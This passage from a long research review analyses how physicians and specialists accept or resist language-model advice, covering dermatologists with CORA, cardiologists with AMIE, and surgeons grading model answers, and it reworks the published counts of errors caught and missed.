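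Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. Since they missed the errors in about 67%, they must have edited roughly another quarter without correcting the error. About four in ten of the missed errors were therefore in drafts that a physician had edited. Some of these physicians may have adjusted the tone or added a greeting without checking the medicine. Others may have read the incorrect sentence without noticing the error, like the students who opened the drug reference and still prescribed the dangerous drug.

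Fourteen of the 18 drafts were sound, so this simulation comes closer to a system that is usually right. In the survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Only 70% called them accurate, so some physicians seem to have trusted drafts that they did not think were accurate.

Biro and colleagues' simulation also lacked an unaided group, but this matters less when the error is a false statement. A physician writing her own reply would be unlikely to make the same false statement that the researchers put in the draft, so if her reply includes it, the statement almost certainly came from the draft. Omissions are harder to attribute to the draft. If it left out a warning to go to hospital, she might have forgotten the warning in her own reply too.

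The rates in the two studies can't be compared directly because Biro and colleagues counted errors that physicians left in a text, while Qazi and colleagues scored answers that physicians wrote themselves. Still, it seems important that physicians missed so many errors when their only task was to review the text. This fits Lyell and Coiera's account of verification, since checking a draft can mean going through the patient's record.

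### Errors that researchers choose

Few trials have planted errors so far. A later trial from Qazi and colleagues' group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the same design to test a warning about unreliable advice. It involved 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases.

Planting errors gives researchers control, but the errors are not ones the model made. The group with unmodified advice received error-free recommendations, so ChatGPT-4o presumably diagnosed the woman's myasthenia gravis correctly. Her symptoms and antibodies fit the disease well, and many physicians would have recognized it too.

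A model's own mistakes are more likely when the findings are ambiguous or the disease is rare. Fewer physicians will start with the right diagnosis in such cases, so there will be fewer harmful reversals. But those who do will probably be less sure of it, and there may be no plain contradiction, such as a missing electromyogram, to warn them that the advice is wrong. Depending on which effect is larger, planted errors could make physicians look either more or less vulnerable to a model's real mistakes than they are. Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study is a useful check because its errors were the model's own.

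## A study of dermatologists facing a language model's own errors

In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians saw the language model's own answers, with no errors planted in them, and the sources it cited. Many developers treat such citations as the main safeguard against a language model's mistakes, because a doctor who doubts an answer can read the source.

### CORA and the sixteen questions

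Before answering a question, the system, CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), searches 72 European dermatology guidelines and a standard textbook, then checks whether the passages it found are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it rewrites the search to fill the gap and tries again, for up to three rounds. The ten most relevant passages go to a language model, Llama-4 Scout, which chooses an answer and lists the passages it used.

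Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, took part. Three were residents, and 20 of the other 43 had at least ten years' experience after residency. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions from medical question collections, the physicians first chose an answer on their own. They then saw CORA's answer with up to five cited passages, judged whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer, and then kept or changed their own. The researchers asked them to judge the passages separately from whether they thought CORA was right, and the invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

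On these questions, CORA returned only the letter of its chosen option and the passages, without the paragraphs of explanation a doctor gets from ChatGPT.

### What happened in 736 decisions

The rise in accuracy mentioned earlier, from 70.8% to 82.6%, came from 110 corrected answers against 23 lost ones. Of the other answers, 498 stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. The published rates make it possible to work out how these counts divide between CORA's right and wrong answers:

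| | CORA right (644) | CORA wrong (92) |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right at first (521)** | 473: she keeps the right answer in 467 and loses it in 6 | 48: she keeps the right answer in 31 and loses it in 17 |
| **Physician wrong at first (215)** | 171: she corrects her answer in 110 and keeps an error in 61 | 44: she is still wrong in all 44 |

When they disagreed with the model, physicians took right advice in 110 of 171 cases (an adoption rate of 64.3%) and kept a right answer in 31 of 48 (a resistance rate of 64.6%). They gave up a right answer in the other 35% of those 48 cases, which leaves a gap of 29 percentage points between taking right advice and giving up a right answer. By the rough estimate given earlier, the gap for Goddard's GPs was about four points.

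Even so, a physician who copied CORA's answer every time would have been right in 87.5% of cases, about five percentage points more than the physicians in the study. They gave up 17 right answers after wrong advice, but they also kept 61 wrong answers when CORA's answer was right.

The counts also give a measure of error overlap. If the errors of physicians and CORA had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 27 decisions. Both were wrong in 44, probably because some questions were hard for everyone. (They may not have chosen the same wrong option.)

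The six harmful reversals in the top left cell are odd because the physician abandoned a right answer that CORA had also chosen. The published percentages imply that in four of the six, the physician had judged at least one source to support CORA's answer, so distrust of the sources could explain only two. Second thoughts or misclicks seem more likely. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reported the same behaviour, and found that experts were more likely than non-experts to give up a right answer that the AI had confirmed.

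These stray changes were rare, at six in 473. At that rate, fewer than one of the 17 reversals that followed wrong advice would have happened anyway. The true number may be somewhat higher, because seeing CORA agree probably kept some physicians from changing their answers.

Most of the 110 corrections probably came from CORA's answer or its sources, rather than from physicians simply thinking again. If a second look often led to corrections, some physicians should have found the right answer in the 44 decisions where their first answer and CORA's were both wrong, but none did. With so few decisions, a true correction rate of up to about 7% from rethinking alone is still possible, and these questions may have been harder than the rest.

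### When a wrong answer seems to have support

The physicians' behaviour changed sharply with their view of the sources. The table covers disagreements in which either the physician or CORA was right. An answer counts as supported if the physician judged that at least one passage supported it.

| | She saw support | She saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Took CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
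| Kept her own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| CORA was the one who was right | 121 of 144 (84%) | 50 of 75 (67%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a wrong answer seemed to have support, compared with 2 of 25 cases when it did not.

Chanda and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry, with support helping physicians adopt correct advice but making it harder for them to resist wrong advice. Both results arise because physicians switched far more often when they saw support. With support, the switching rate was 43 percentage points higher when CORA was right and 57 points higher when it was wrong.

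A source can be about the right disease without showing which answer is correct. One of the study's questions asked physicians to choose between two forms of rosacea, a skin condition that reddens the face. In an invented version of that question, the patient has lasting redness and visible small blood vessels but no spots, which points to the erythematotelangiectatic form. CORA chooses the papulopustular form and cites a passage saying that patients with it have lasting redness in the centre of the face. The passage is accurate and matches the patient, but lasting redness occurs in both forms, and only spots, which this patient lacks, would favour CORA's answer. A dermatologist who checks that the passage fits the patient, but not whether it also fits the other form, will find support for the wrong answer.

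Physicians could still reasonably use the sources as a guide. Across all 736 decisions, CORA was right about 92% of the time when they saw support for its answer and 73% of the time when they didn't. But half of the wrong answers (46 of 92) also seemed to have support, so looking for missing support would have failed to catch them.

Physicians also made errors by distrusting CORA. When they saw no support for its answer, they rejected it 33 times when it was right, more than twice the 15 times they gave up their own right answer because they did see support. Even when CORA's sources looked unconvincing, it was right twice as often as the physician in these disagreements. To get the highest average accuracy, a hospital would have told its dermatologists always to follow CORA, but they would then have lost all 48 of their right answers that CORA contradicted.

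### Did the citations cause the reversals?

The difference between 8 of 23 and 23 of 25 is too large to be plausibly due to chance alone, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. For the 23 decisions with apparent support, the 95% confidence interval for the resistance rate runs from 17% to 53%, and even that is probably too narrow. CORA's 92 wrong answers came from only about 40 questions, because several physicians often answered the same one. The researchers calculated the interval by resampling physicians but not questions, so it doesn't account for the chance that a few unusually misleading passages produced many of the 15 reversals.

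A more serious problem is that the researchers did not control which answers seemed to have support. The physicians judged that themselves, after choosing their own answer and seeing CORA's. A dermatologist who is certain of her diagnosis may decide that a contrary passage proves nothing and keep her answer, while a colleague who was half guessing may find the same passage persuasive and switch. Confidence could then explain both the judgement and the decision, even if the passage had no effect on either. Physicians agreed only moderately at best on whether a given passage supported CORA's answer, so their confidence could have influenced those judgements.

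Finding out would require assigning the sources at random, as Chanda and colleagues propose. Some physicians would get a passage that proves the answer, others one that only covers the same topic, and others none. Chanda and colleagues also cite a study by Ding and colleagues in which citations made people trust a language model's answers more, even when the citations were picked at random. That supports a causal effect, but the participants were not experts, and the study measured reported trust, not whether people gave up a diagnosis.

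Fluent writing alone may be less persuasive to doctors than to laypeople. Columbia DBMI describes a study of nearly 800 people using a dermatology AI that explained its answers in plain language. Persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the AI's answer whether or not it was right, but this effect fell sharply with clinical training. Citations might still persuade doctors, because they learn to read sources when they are unsure.

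Outdated answers in the exam key could also have inflated the count, because a physician who followed an accurate guideline passage would then count as misled. There were only 15 reversals, so even a few outdated answers would noticeably affect the count.

### How far the result might travel

The study made checking unusually easy. Physicians had at most five passages to read, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and had to judge each passage before they could continue. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, readers used Perplexity, a commercial system that searches the web. Its responses cited an average of 13 sources each, and its output included false statements in 11.5% of cases. A reader with patients waiting will probably open few of those sources and may be reassured by how many there are.

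Sources may also be worse in ordinary use than in the study. The researchers included only questions for which CORA had rated its passages sufficient, less than half of the full set. Stanford HAI's *Generating medical errors* reports that when GPT-4, a much older model, was tested with retrieval, the cited references failed to support 30% of individual statements. The physicians' 92% resistance rate is encouraging for cases where the source plainly fails to support the claim, provided the doctor reads the source.

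The researchers chose Llama-4 Scout partly because a hospital can run it on its own computers and keep the version fixed, but stronger models were available. When CORA ran on GPT-5, it correctly answered 93.0% of the 2,207 exam questions for which its passages were judged sufficient. The researchers also tested both versions, without physicians, on free-text questions from recent case reports. The GPT-5 version got 80.5% right and the Llama 4 version 62.2%, so errors could be much more common on unusual patients than on exam questions. A better model would give doctors fewer wrong answers to resist, but it is unknown whether the remaining ones would come with more convincing sources.

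Multiple-choice questions could raise or lower the resistance rate. The right answer is always on the screen, which may help a physician keep it, but switching takes one click and a wrong answer harms no patient. The physicians also answered before they saw CORA's choice, which may have made them more resistant.

### Was it automation bias?

Chanda and colleagues argue that their physicians relied on CORA selectively and did not show automation bias, which they would expect to produce high adoption and a resistance rate near zero. But automation bias can be real and harmful without determining every decision, and by their standard hardly anyone has ever found it in doctors. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the very experienced radiologists were still right 45.5% of the time when the advice was wrong, yet *Augmentation or erosion?* treats that experiment as the clearest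 estimate of automation bias available.

The physicians did show some discernment overall, as the 29-point gap suggests. But much of it came from judging the sources, and it nearly disappeared once an answer seemed to have support. In those cases, physicians followed correct advice 77% of the time and abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice 65% of the time. With only 23 cases of wrong advice, the data can't rule out that they couldn't tell correct advice from wrong.

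Automation bias usually means using a computer's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. These physicians did some weighing, since they had to read the passages, but CORA had chosen every passage and they had instructions not to consult anything else. A dermatologist who stops looking because the system's own sources agree with it has left the search for evidence to the system, even if she reads carefully. That seems close enough to count as automation bias, although the study can't show how many of the physicians would have looked further if they had been free to.

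### Other before-and-after studies

Few other studies record specialists' answers with and without a language model's own advice and also report how many right answers they changed to wrong ones. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists interpreted findings from brain MRI reports with and without DeepSeek-R1. They changed 128 of 500 readings, 104 for the better and 24 for the worse. The table compares this study with CORA and the study of rare orthopaedic diseases mentioned earlier, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its figures for the MRI study are based on the assumption that all 24 harmful changes began as right answers.

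| Study | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 110 of 215 (51%) | 23 of 521 (4%) |
| *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* | 104 of 114 (91%) | 24 of 386 (6%) |
| *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* | 435 of 872 (50%) | 0 of 808 (0%) |

The last column makes reliance look safer than it is, because in most of these cases the model agreed with the doctor. CORA's 4% rises to 35% when only its wrong answers are counted. The same calculation isn't possible for the MRI study without knowing when DeepSeek-R1 was wrong. The radiologists in that study corrected nearly all their errors, which could mean that they recognised good advice or that they followed nearly all advice. Junior radiologists changed 30.0% of their readings and senior ones 21.2%.

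Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested 28 physicians, half of them haematologists, on five real cases each. The physicians diagnosed each case on their own, again after seeing ChatGPT-o1's ten most likely diagnoses, and a third time after seeing the model's reasoning. Less experienced doctors improved but the haematologists did not, probably because they had done well from the start. The odds that a physician's answer would stay the same or get worse were about 46 times as high when the right diagnosis was missing from the list as when it was there.

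That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a list without the right diagnosis can hardly help anyone find it. The figure also combines physicians who failed to improve with those who dropped a right answer, so it can't be used to estimate harm. Seeing the model's reasoning did not help physicians recover from its errors.

*Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance* reports that trainees' accuracy on brain tumours rose from 48.0% to 58.8% after they saw a model's suggestions. This is a net gain, so trainees may have changed many correct answers to wrong ones, or none.

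Physicians in the orthopaedic study kept all 808 of their right answers, which looks like the best evidence that specialists can resist a model's errors, but few of those answers were tested against wrong advice. Claude's first diagnosis was wrong in only four of the 40 cases, and at least half of the physicians in each seniority group had also missed those four, so wrong advice could have overturned at most 80 right answers, and possibly far fewer. It is also slightly surprising that nobody lost a right answer through second thoughts, since the rate of stray changes among CORA's physicians would have produced about ten losses among 808 right answers. The orthopaedic physicians repeated the cases on the same day, after a warning that Claude could be wrong, so they may have stuck to any answer they already felt sure of.

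Claude's answer still helped physicians in one of the four cases it got wrong. Its first diagnosis was incorrect for a patient with asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, a rare disorder in which a narrow chest restricts breathing, but its list of five alternatives included the right one. Most of the senior physicians had missed the disease on their own, and most named it after reading the list.

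## Specialists and language models on complex cases

Most research on overreliance is about systems that are usually right. Language models are wrong too often on complex cases to fit that description well, even when they do better than doctors.

### How often models are right on hard cases

In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published a study in *Science* comparing doctors with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. One experiment used the records of 76 real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the researchers tested the model at three points, from triage to admission. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) adds that two attending physicians (fully trained doctors) in internal medicine made their own diagnoses,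 and that two others graded the answers without knowing which came from the model.

At triage, the model gave the right diagnosis or one close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two physicians, according to epocrates. It still misdiagnosed 25 of the 76 patients. The model's lead was largest at triage, which is the hardest of the three points because the doctor knows least about the patient.

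Newer models are probably right more often. The GPT-5 version of CORA, for example, answered 80.5% of its free-text questions from case reports correctly. But several of the 2026 tests score the overall quality of an answer, and those scores can't be converted into error rates. In *CardioBench* (2026), a set of real cardiology tasks, GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 62.55 points out of 100. Models did fairly well at combining test reports and managing long-term medication, but poorly at reading ECGs. A cardiologist who came to trust a model's advice on medication could therefore trust it too much on an ECG.

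Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, compared second opinions from eight models on difficult published cases. A language model calibrated against physicians' ratings graded the opinions on criteria such as factual grounding, management and safety. GPT-5.6-Sol came first on every component, but the ranking does not measure how often doctors would make mistakes by following its advice.

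The emergency cases give a rough idea of how often wrong advice could cause harm. The table uses the results of the better of the two physicians and assumes that her errors were independent of the model's.

| | Model right (51) | Model wrong (25) |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right (42)** | 28 | 14 |
| **Physician wrong (34)** | 23 | 11 |

Wrong advice could overturn a right diagnosis in 14 of 76 cases (18%), compared with 7.5% in the earlier example of a system with 90% accuracy. But right advice could correct a wrong diagnosis in 23 cases, so doctors who disagree with the model would still be right more often if they followed it.

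Even errors this frequent may not keep doctors alert, because a doctor only becomes suspicious of errors that she finds out about. The right diagnosis of a rare disease may take months to emerge, and by then she may have forgotten what the model suggested. In the flight simulator experiments, people whose automated monitor was consistently poor were also complacent.

### Do doctors and models fail on the same cases?

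The table's count of 14 cases assumes that the physician and the model err independently. With the same accuracy figures, the true number could be anywhere from 0 to 25, depending on how much their errors overlap.

Researchers have measured in only a few settings how much the errors of doctors and language models overlap. Amoei and colleagues cite a study by Zöller and colleagues that compared physicians and models on the same 2,133 vignettes. The physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors did from each other. This is encouraging for doctors who use a model as a second opinion, but less so for anyone who uses one model to check another. The models may just be very similar to each other, so the result doesn't show that doctors and models err independently.

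Other evidence suggests that some cases are difficult for both doctors and AI. The dermatologists and CORA were wrong on the same cases more often than chance would predict. Amoei and colleagues cite a mammography study by Jiang and colleagues in which lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI.

Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that uses a language model and has published the four-cell count for its own unaided clinicians and a fixed version of the model. They propose that hospitals make this count before adopting a model, and reject it if, for example, shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. The test would need a large sample. With the error rates in their illustration, a pair whose errors were independent would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. A sample of hard cases could be smaller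 because errors are more common, but the hospital would also have to establish the right answer for each case.

### Generalists with GPT-4

In the first trials of language models as advisers, doctors seem to have lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 hardly improved physicians' scores. Yet GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than physicians with or without access to it, as O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) recount in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*.

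Goh and colleagues' second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), covered treatment decisions. Ninety-two physicians worked through five written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took longer than those without it. Bokov and colleagues note that the physicians with GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Physicians in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues also did not clearly outperform the AI alone, though they improved whether it gave its opinion first or second.

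None of these results meets Schemmer and colleagues' stricter standard, under which the doctor must also outperform the adviser. A specialist might come closer because she can add her own knowledge. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and these trials used written cases rather than real patients' records.

### General cardiologists with AMIE

O'Sullivan and colleagues tested nine general cardiologists, who specialise in heart disease but not in its inherited forms, on difficult real cases. They used the records of 107 consecutive patients from a Stanford centre for inherited heart disease. Many had a suspected inherited cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle that can cause sudden death in young adults.

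The AI advice came from AMIE, an experimental system that Google built on its Gemini 2.0 Flash model. AMIE drafted an assessment using four worked examples, searched the web, criticised the draft and revised it. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, and only one, chosen at random, could see AMIE's assessment and ask it questions. Both could look at the original scans and tracings, while AMIE had only the written reports. One of three subspecialists then compared the two cardiologists' answers without knowing which cardiologist had access to AMIE.

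| Subspecialists' judgement | Cardiologist alone | Cardiologist with AMIE | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a clinically significant error | 26 of 107 (24.3%) | 14 of 107 (13.1%) | 0.033 |
| Leaves out important content | 40 of 107 (37.4%) | 19 of 107 (17.8%) | 0.0021 |
| Better answer overall (22 ties) | 35 of 107 (32.7%) | 50 of 107 (46.7%) | 0.02 |

The reductions in errors and omissions are fairly convincing. The evidence for an overall preference is weaker than it looks, because O'Sullivan and colleagues compared the two percentages as if they came from separate groups. A sign test, the usual choice when a judge picks one of two answers, gives a p-value of about 0.1 on the same counts.

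The subspecialists came from the centre whose specialists had helped refine AMIE's instructions, so they may have preferred answers that resembled their own. They may also have guessed which answers were written with AMIE's help, since those tended to be longer. Neither problem seems large enough to explain why omissions fell by half.

Much of the benefit came from reminders, so a printed checklist might have achieved some of it. For the supplement to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the subspecialists' comments by type. The supplement lists ten complaints that unassisted cardiologists had left out genetic testing or screening of the patient's family, and five such complaints about assisted cardiologists.

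Although answers were better on average with AMIE, some were worse. The p-value for clinically significant errors depends only on the cases in which exactly one of the two answers contained such an error. Working backwards from the p-value gives roughly 30 such cases. In about 21, only the cardiologist working alone made an error, and in about nine, only the cardiologist with AMIE did. Any harm from AMIE's advice is most likely to be among those nine. However, different cardiologists wrote the two answers, so some of the nine errors would probably have occurred without AMIE.

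### Why the trial cannot count caught errors

The subspecialists did not grade AMIE's own assessments in the trial, so the trial does not show how many of AMIE's errors the cardiologists caught. The subspecialists had graded an older version in an earlier study, *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), which compared AMIE with three general cardiologists from outside Stanford on 204 patients. AMIE made clinically significant errors in 20.6% of its answers, and the cardiologists in 10.8% of theirs.

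If AMIE was wrong equally often in the later trial, about 22 of its 107 assessments contained a clinically significant error. The final answers of the assisted cardiologists contained 14. Very different behaviour could have produced that number:

| | AMIE's errors in final answers | Cardiologists' own errors in final answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists who caught every AMIE error | 0 of 22 | 14 | 14 |
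| Cardiologists who missed most AMIE errors | 14 of 22 | 0 | 14 |

In the first row, the cardiologists show no automation bias, and AMIE helps them avoid about half of the 26 errors they would have made alone. In the second, they repeat nearly two thirds of AMIE's errors, but AMIE prevents all of their own. The trial would have reported the same net benefit in both cases.

The second row gives a rough minimum for how many of AMIE's errors the cardiologists avoided. If AMIE made 22 errors and only 14 final answers contained any, the cardiologists must have avoided at least eight, or 36%. However, the figure of 22 could easily be wrong. The trial's underlying model was different and may have been more accurate, but the graders may also have become stricter, since unassisted cardiologists made errors in 10.8% of cases in the earlier study and 24.3% in the trial. If stricter grading raised AMIE's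 error rate in the same proportion, it would have been wrong in about 50 cases, and the cardiologists would have avoided at least 72% of its errors. If AMIE was wrong in only 11 cases, they may have avoided none.

The same subspecialists could settle this by grading AMIE's 107 assessments and matching its errors to those in the cardiologists' answers. That would take about half as much grading as the trial did.

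The 2024 study came closer to measuring reliance, because each cardiologist first answered alone. Two months later, she saw her answer beside AMIE's and could revise it. The cardiologists changed 195 of the 204 answers. Subspecialists preferred the revised answer in 63.7% of cases and the original in 3.4% (about seven cases).

O'Sullivan and colleagues took this to suggest that the cardiologists could use AMIE's good advice and disregard its errors. But a preference reflects the net effect of good and bad changes, so the small number of worse answers (seven, against AMIE's 42 clinically significant errors) doesn't show how many errors carried over into the revised answers. A cardiologist who added family screening and also copied an unnecessary scan could still have a better answer than before. Error rates for the revised answers would have shown how many carried over, but the subspecialists'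 reported rates cover only the original answers and AMIE's.

When judging only the most likely diagnosis, the subspecialists preferred the revised version in about 45 cases and the original in about five. That ratio of roughly nine to one is much better than the two gains for every loss among doctors who used ILIAD and QMR, but a judge's preference is a looser measure than whether the right diagnosis appears on a list.

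The errors also differed in kind. Of the clinically significant errors that subspecialists described in the cardiologists' work, 92% were omissions, such as a missed diagnosis or a test they should have ordered. About 65% of AMIE's were suggestions of unnecessary care, mostly extra scans and monitoring, and 9% involved invasive procedures. AMIE's tendency to suggest too much can help correct cardiologists' omissions, because a doctor can reject an unnecessary scan more easily than she can think of a disease that nobody has mentioned.

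There is some evidence that the cardiologists in the later trial rejected some of AMIE's suggestions. Subspecialists complained of unnecessary procedures or expensive tests three times in answers written with AMIE and six times in those written without it. If the cardiologists had copied all of AMIE's suggestions, and the newer version suggested tests as often as the old one, one would expect more complaints about the answers written with AMIE.

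At least a few of AMIE's errors seem to have got past the cardiologists who used it. One assisted cardiologist discussed mavacamten, a drug for patients whose thickened heart muscle obstructs blood flow, for a patient with no obstruction. Subspecialists had made the same complaint about AMIE in 2024. Another assisted cardiologist left out a patient's history of treatment with Adriamycin, a cancer drug that can damage the heart. According to the automated summary of the comments, AMIE had also missed this history, but an unassisted cardiologist had not. This looks like an omission error, although the assisted cardiologist might have overlooked the history without AMIE too.

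### The hallucinations that cardiologists reported

After each case, the assisted cardiologist recorded whether AMIE had hallucinated, which mostly meant stating something that the patient's records did not support. The cardiologists reported a clinically significant hallucination in 6.5% of cases. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists who oversee a model identify its hallucinations "most often". The trial can't show this, because it counted only the hallucinations that a cardiologist noticed.

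The supplement gives each cardiologist's answers as proportions, from which one can recover the counts:

| Cardiologist | Cases with AMIE | Serious hallucinations reported | Serious omissions reported | Cases where AMIE saved time | Cases where AMIE caused delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| C2 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| C3 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| C4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
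| C5 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C6 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| C7 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| C8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C9 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| **All** | **107** | **7** | **7** | **54** | **20** |

Cardiologist C9 assessed fewer than a tenth of the cases but reported three of the seven serious hallucinations and three of the seven serious omissions. C7 saved time on every case and reported none of either. If AMIE had really hallucinated in 30% of cases, as it did on C9's count, C7 would have had less than a 1% chance of meeting no hallucinations in 14 cases. If the true rate was 6.5% throughout, C9 would have had about a 2% chance of meeting three or more in ten. (The second figure is less striking than it sounds, because C9 is the most extreme of nine people.)

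The four cardiologists who saved time in most of their cases (C1, C2, C4 and C7) reported one serious hallucination in 52 cases. The other five reported six in 55. The first group may have checked less. Alternatively, finding a hallucination takes time, so cardiologists who happened to encounter one could not report a time saving. With seven hallucinations in total, the difference could also be due to chance. Still, less checking would produce this pattern, which is a reason to doubt that 6.5% is AMIE's true rate.

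The cardiologists could sometimes correct AMIE by questioning it. In one case, it described abnormal ridges in the muscle of the left ventricle that were not in the scan report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist asked about it. Dialogue may therefore make errors easier to expose, although the cardiologist had noticed this one before asking. In five comments, cardiologists described AMIE as overconfident or dogmatic. According to the automated summary, it sometimes did not change its answer when they proposed a more plausible diagnosis.

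The specialists also had information that AMIE lacked. In one case, two measurements of the heart's pumping function disagreed, and AMIE, which did not have the test dates, concluded that one must be wrong. The cardiologist saw in the chart that the patient had received treatment between the two tests, so both measurements were right. A doctor who pastes a few test results into ChatGPT creates the same problem, and she may be the only person who can detect it.

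### Senior surgeons grading a model's answers

Marc Leon and colleagues at Stanford asked five senior cardiac surgeons to judge language models' answers to difficult questions in the surgeons' own field. They published an abstract in January 2026, *Human and AI collaboration failures and model performance gaps in cardiac surgery*, and a full paper in May, *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery* (Leon, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

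Three other surgeons wrote 15 scenarios with reference answers. Five models, including o1, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, responded to each scenario. The five raters judged every response on ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it was safe for the patient. Afterwards they saw the reference answer and could change their ratings, though they were instructed to keep to their own judgement.

They changed 7.57% of all ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way. Leon and colleagues call the first figure "overacceptance" and conclude that surgeons mainly err by accepting flawed answers that look sound.

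Like Goddard's 5.2% for general practitioners, the 7.57% has the wrong denominator, because it includes ratings of answers with no flaw to miss. For two of the criteria, the published averages make it possible to work out the share of flaws that surgeons missed, provided that one treats the second rating as correct:

| | Safe for the patient | Free of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that were unfavourable after the reference answer | 49.3% | 45.1% |
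| Share of these that were favourable at first (missed flaws) | 19% | 21% |
| Ratings that were favourable after the reference answer | 50.7% | 54.9% |
| Share of these that were unfavourable at first (false alarms) | 11% | 10% |

On this reading, the surgeons missed about one flaw in five, which is worse than it appears from the 7.57% figure but much better than most results in this field. The primary care physicians who edited AI-drafted messages missed about two in three. But the tasks differed. The surgeons were instructed to judge each answer for safety and hallucinations, unlike a surgeon who asks a model for help on the ward.

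The three-to-one ratio between the two kinds of change is also weaker evidence than it appears, because more ratings were favourable than unfavourable at the start, so more could fall than rise. The published averages imply that between 62% and 81% of the final ratings were favourable. If the figure was 70%, surgeons withdrew about 10% of both their favourable and their unfavourable ratings. For patient safety, they withdrew somewhat more of the favourable ratings (17%) than of the unfavourable ones (12%).

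A changed rating does not necessarily mean that the surgeon had missed an error. Suppose a model recommends one acceptable operation and the reference answer recommends another. A surgeon who first approved the model's plan might mark it down because three respected colleagues chose differently. In that case, she has deferred to the reference, and the study has counted her good initial judgement as overacceptance. The study may also have missed some overacceptance, because revision was optional and some surgeons may have left ratings unchanged that they no longer believed.

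Leon and colleagues measured agreement among the five surgeons with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.08 before the surgeons saw the reference answers and 0.13 afterwards. It should have risen much further if they had all adopted the reference answers, or if those answers had made the flaws obvious, which suggests that neither explains much of the change in their ratings. Because the five senior surgeons still disagreed about which answers were flawed after seeing the same reference answers, their second ratings are a poor standard for judging their first. The estimate that they missed one flaw in five therefore measures how often they changed their minds and is only a rough guide to how often they were wrong.

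The surgeons also made no decisions of their own. A surgeon who rates a plan as safe might still operate differently, so the study can't provide a rate of harmful reversal.

### Inside a subspecialty and at its edge

Suspected inherited cardiomyopathies test the limits of a general cardiologist's expertise. General cardiologists working alone made clinically significant errors in about a quarter of these cases, so there were many errors that good advice could correct. They also knew enough to understand the advice and reject some of it. This may be why AMIE helped them when GPT-4 did little for generalists in Goh and colleagues' first trial, although AMIE was also newer and adapted to the task.

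General cardiologists working at the edge of their expertise probably cannot detect the errors that matter most. Many of the hallucinations they described, such as a finding that was missing from the scan report, contradicted the patient's records, which any careful cardiologist can check. In 2024, subspecialists complained of other errors in AMIE's answers, including misread genetic results, unsuitable drugs and needless invasive procedures. A general cardiologist consults the model because she lacks the expertise to recognise that a genetic variant is harmless, or that a new drug suits only one form of a disease. She would therefore be unlikely to notice such an error and report it as a hallucination.

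A specialist working within her own subspecialty has less to gain from AI advice and is better able to judge it. In *AI in the Hot Seat* (2026), seven models and five physicians answered questions about 12 emergencies during heart attack treatment, and 30 interventional cardiologists graded the answers. The physicians averaged 80.7 out of 120 points, compared with 87.4 for ChatGPT, 80.8 for Claude and 66.2 for Qwen. Always deferring to ChatGPT might have raised these physicians' scores slightly, deferring to Claude would have made no difference, and deferring to Qwen would have lowered them.

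It is still largely unknown whether specialists can tell a model's good advice from its bad advice in their own subspecialty. The cardiac surgeons made no decisions, the figures for the haematologists who consulted ChatGPT-o1 can't be used to estimate harm, and CORA's dermatologists answered exam questions rather than diagnosing complex patients. A direct test would have subspecialists diagnose difficult patients from their own clinics before and after seeing a current model's advice. Other subspecialists would grade the doctor's first answer, the model's answer and the doctor's final answer.

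## Records of decision support in everyday use

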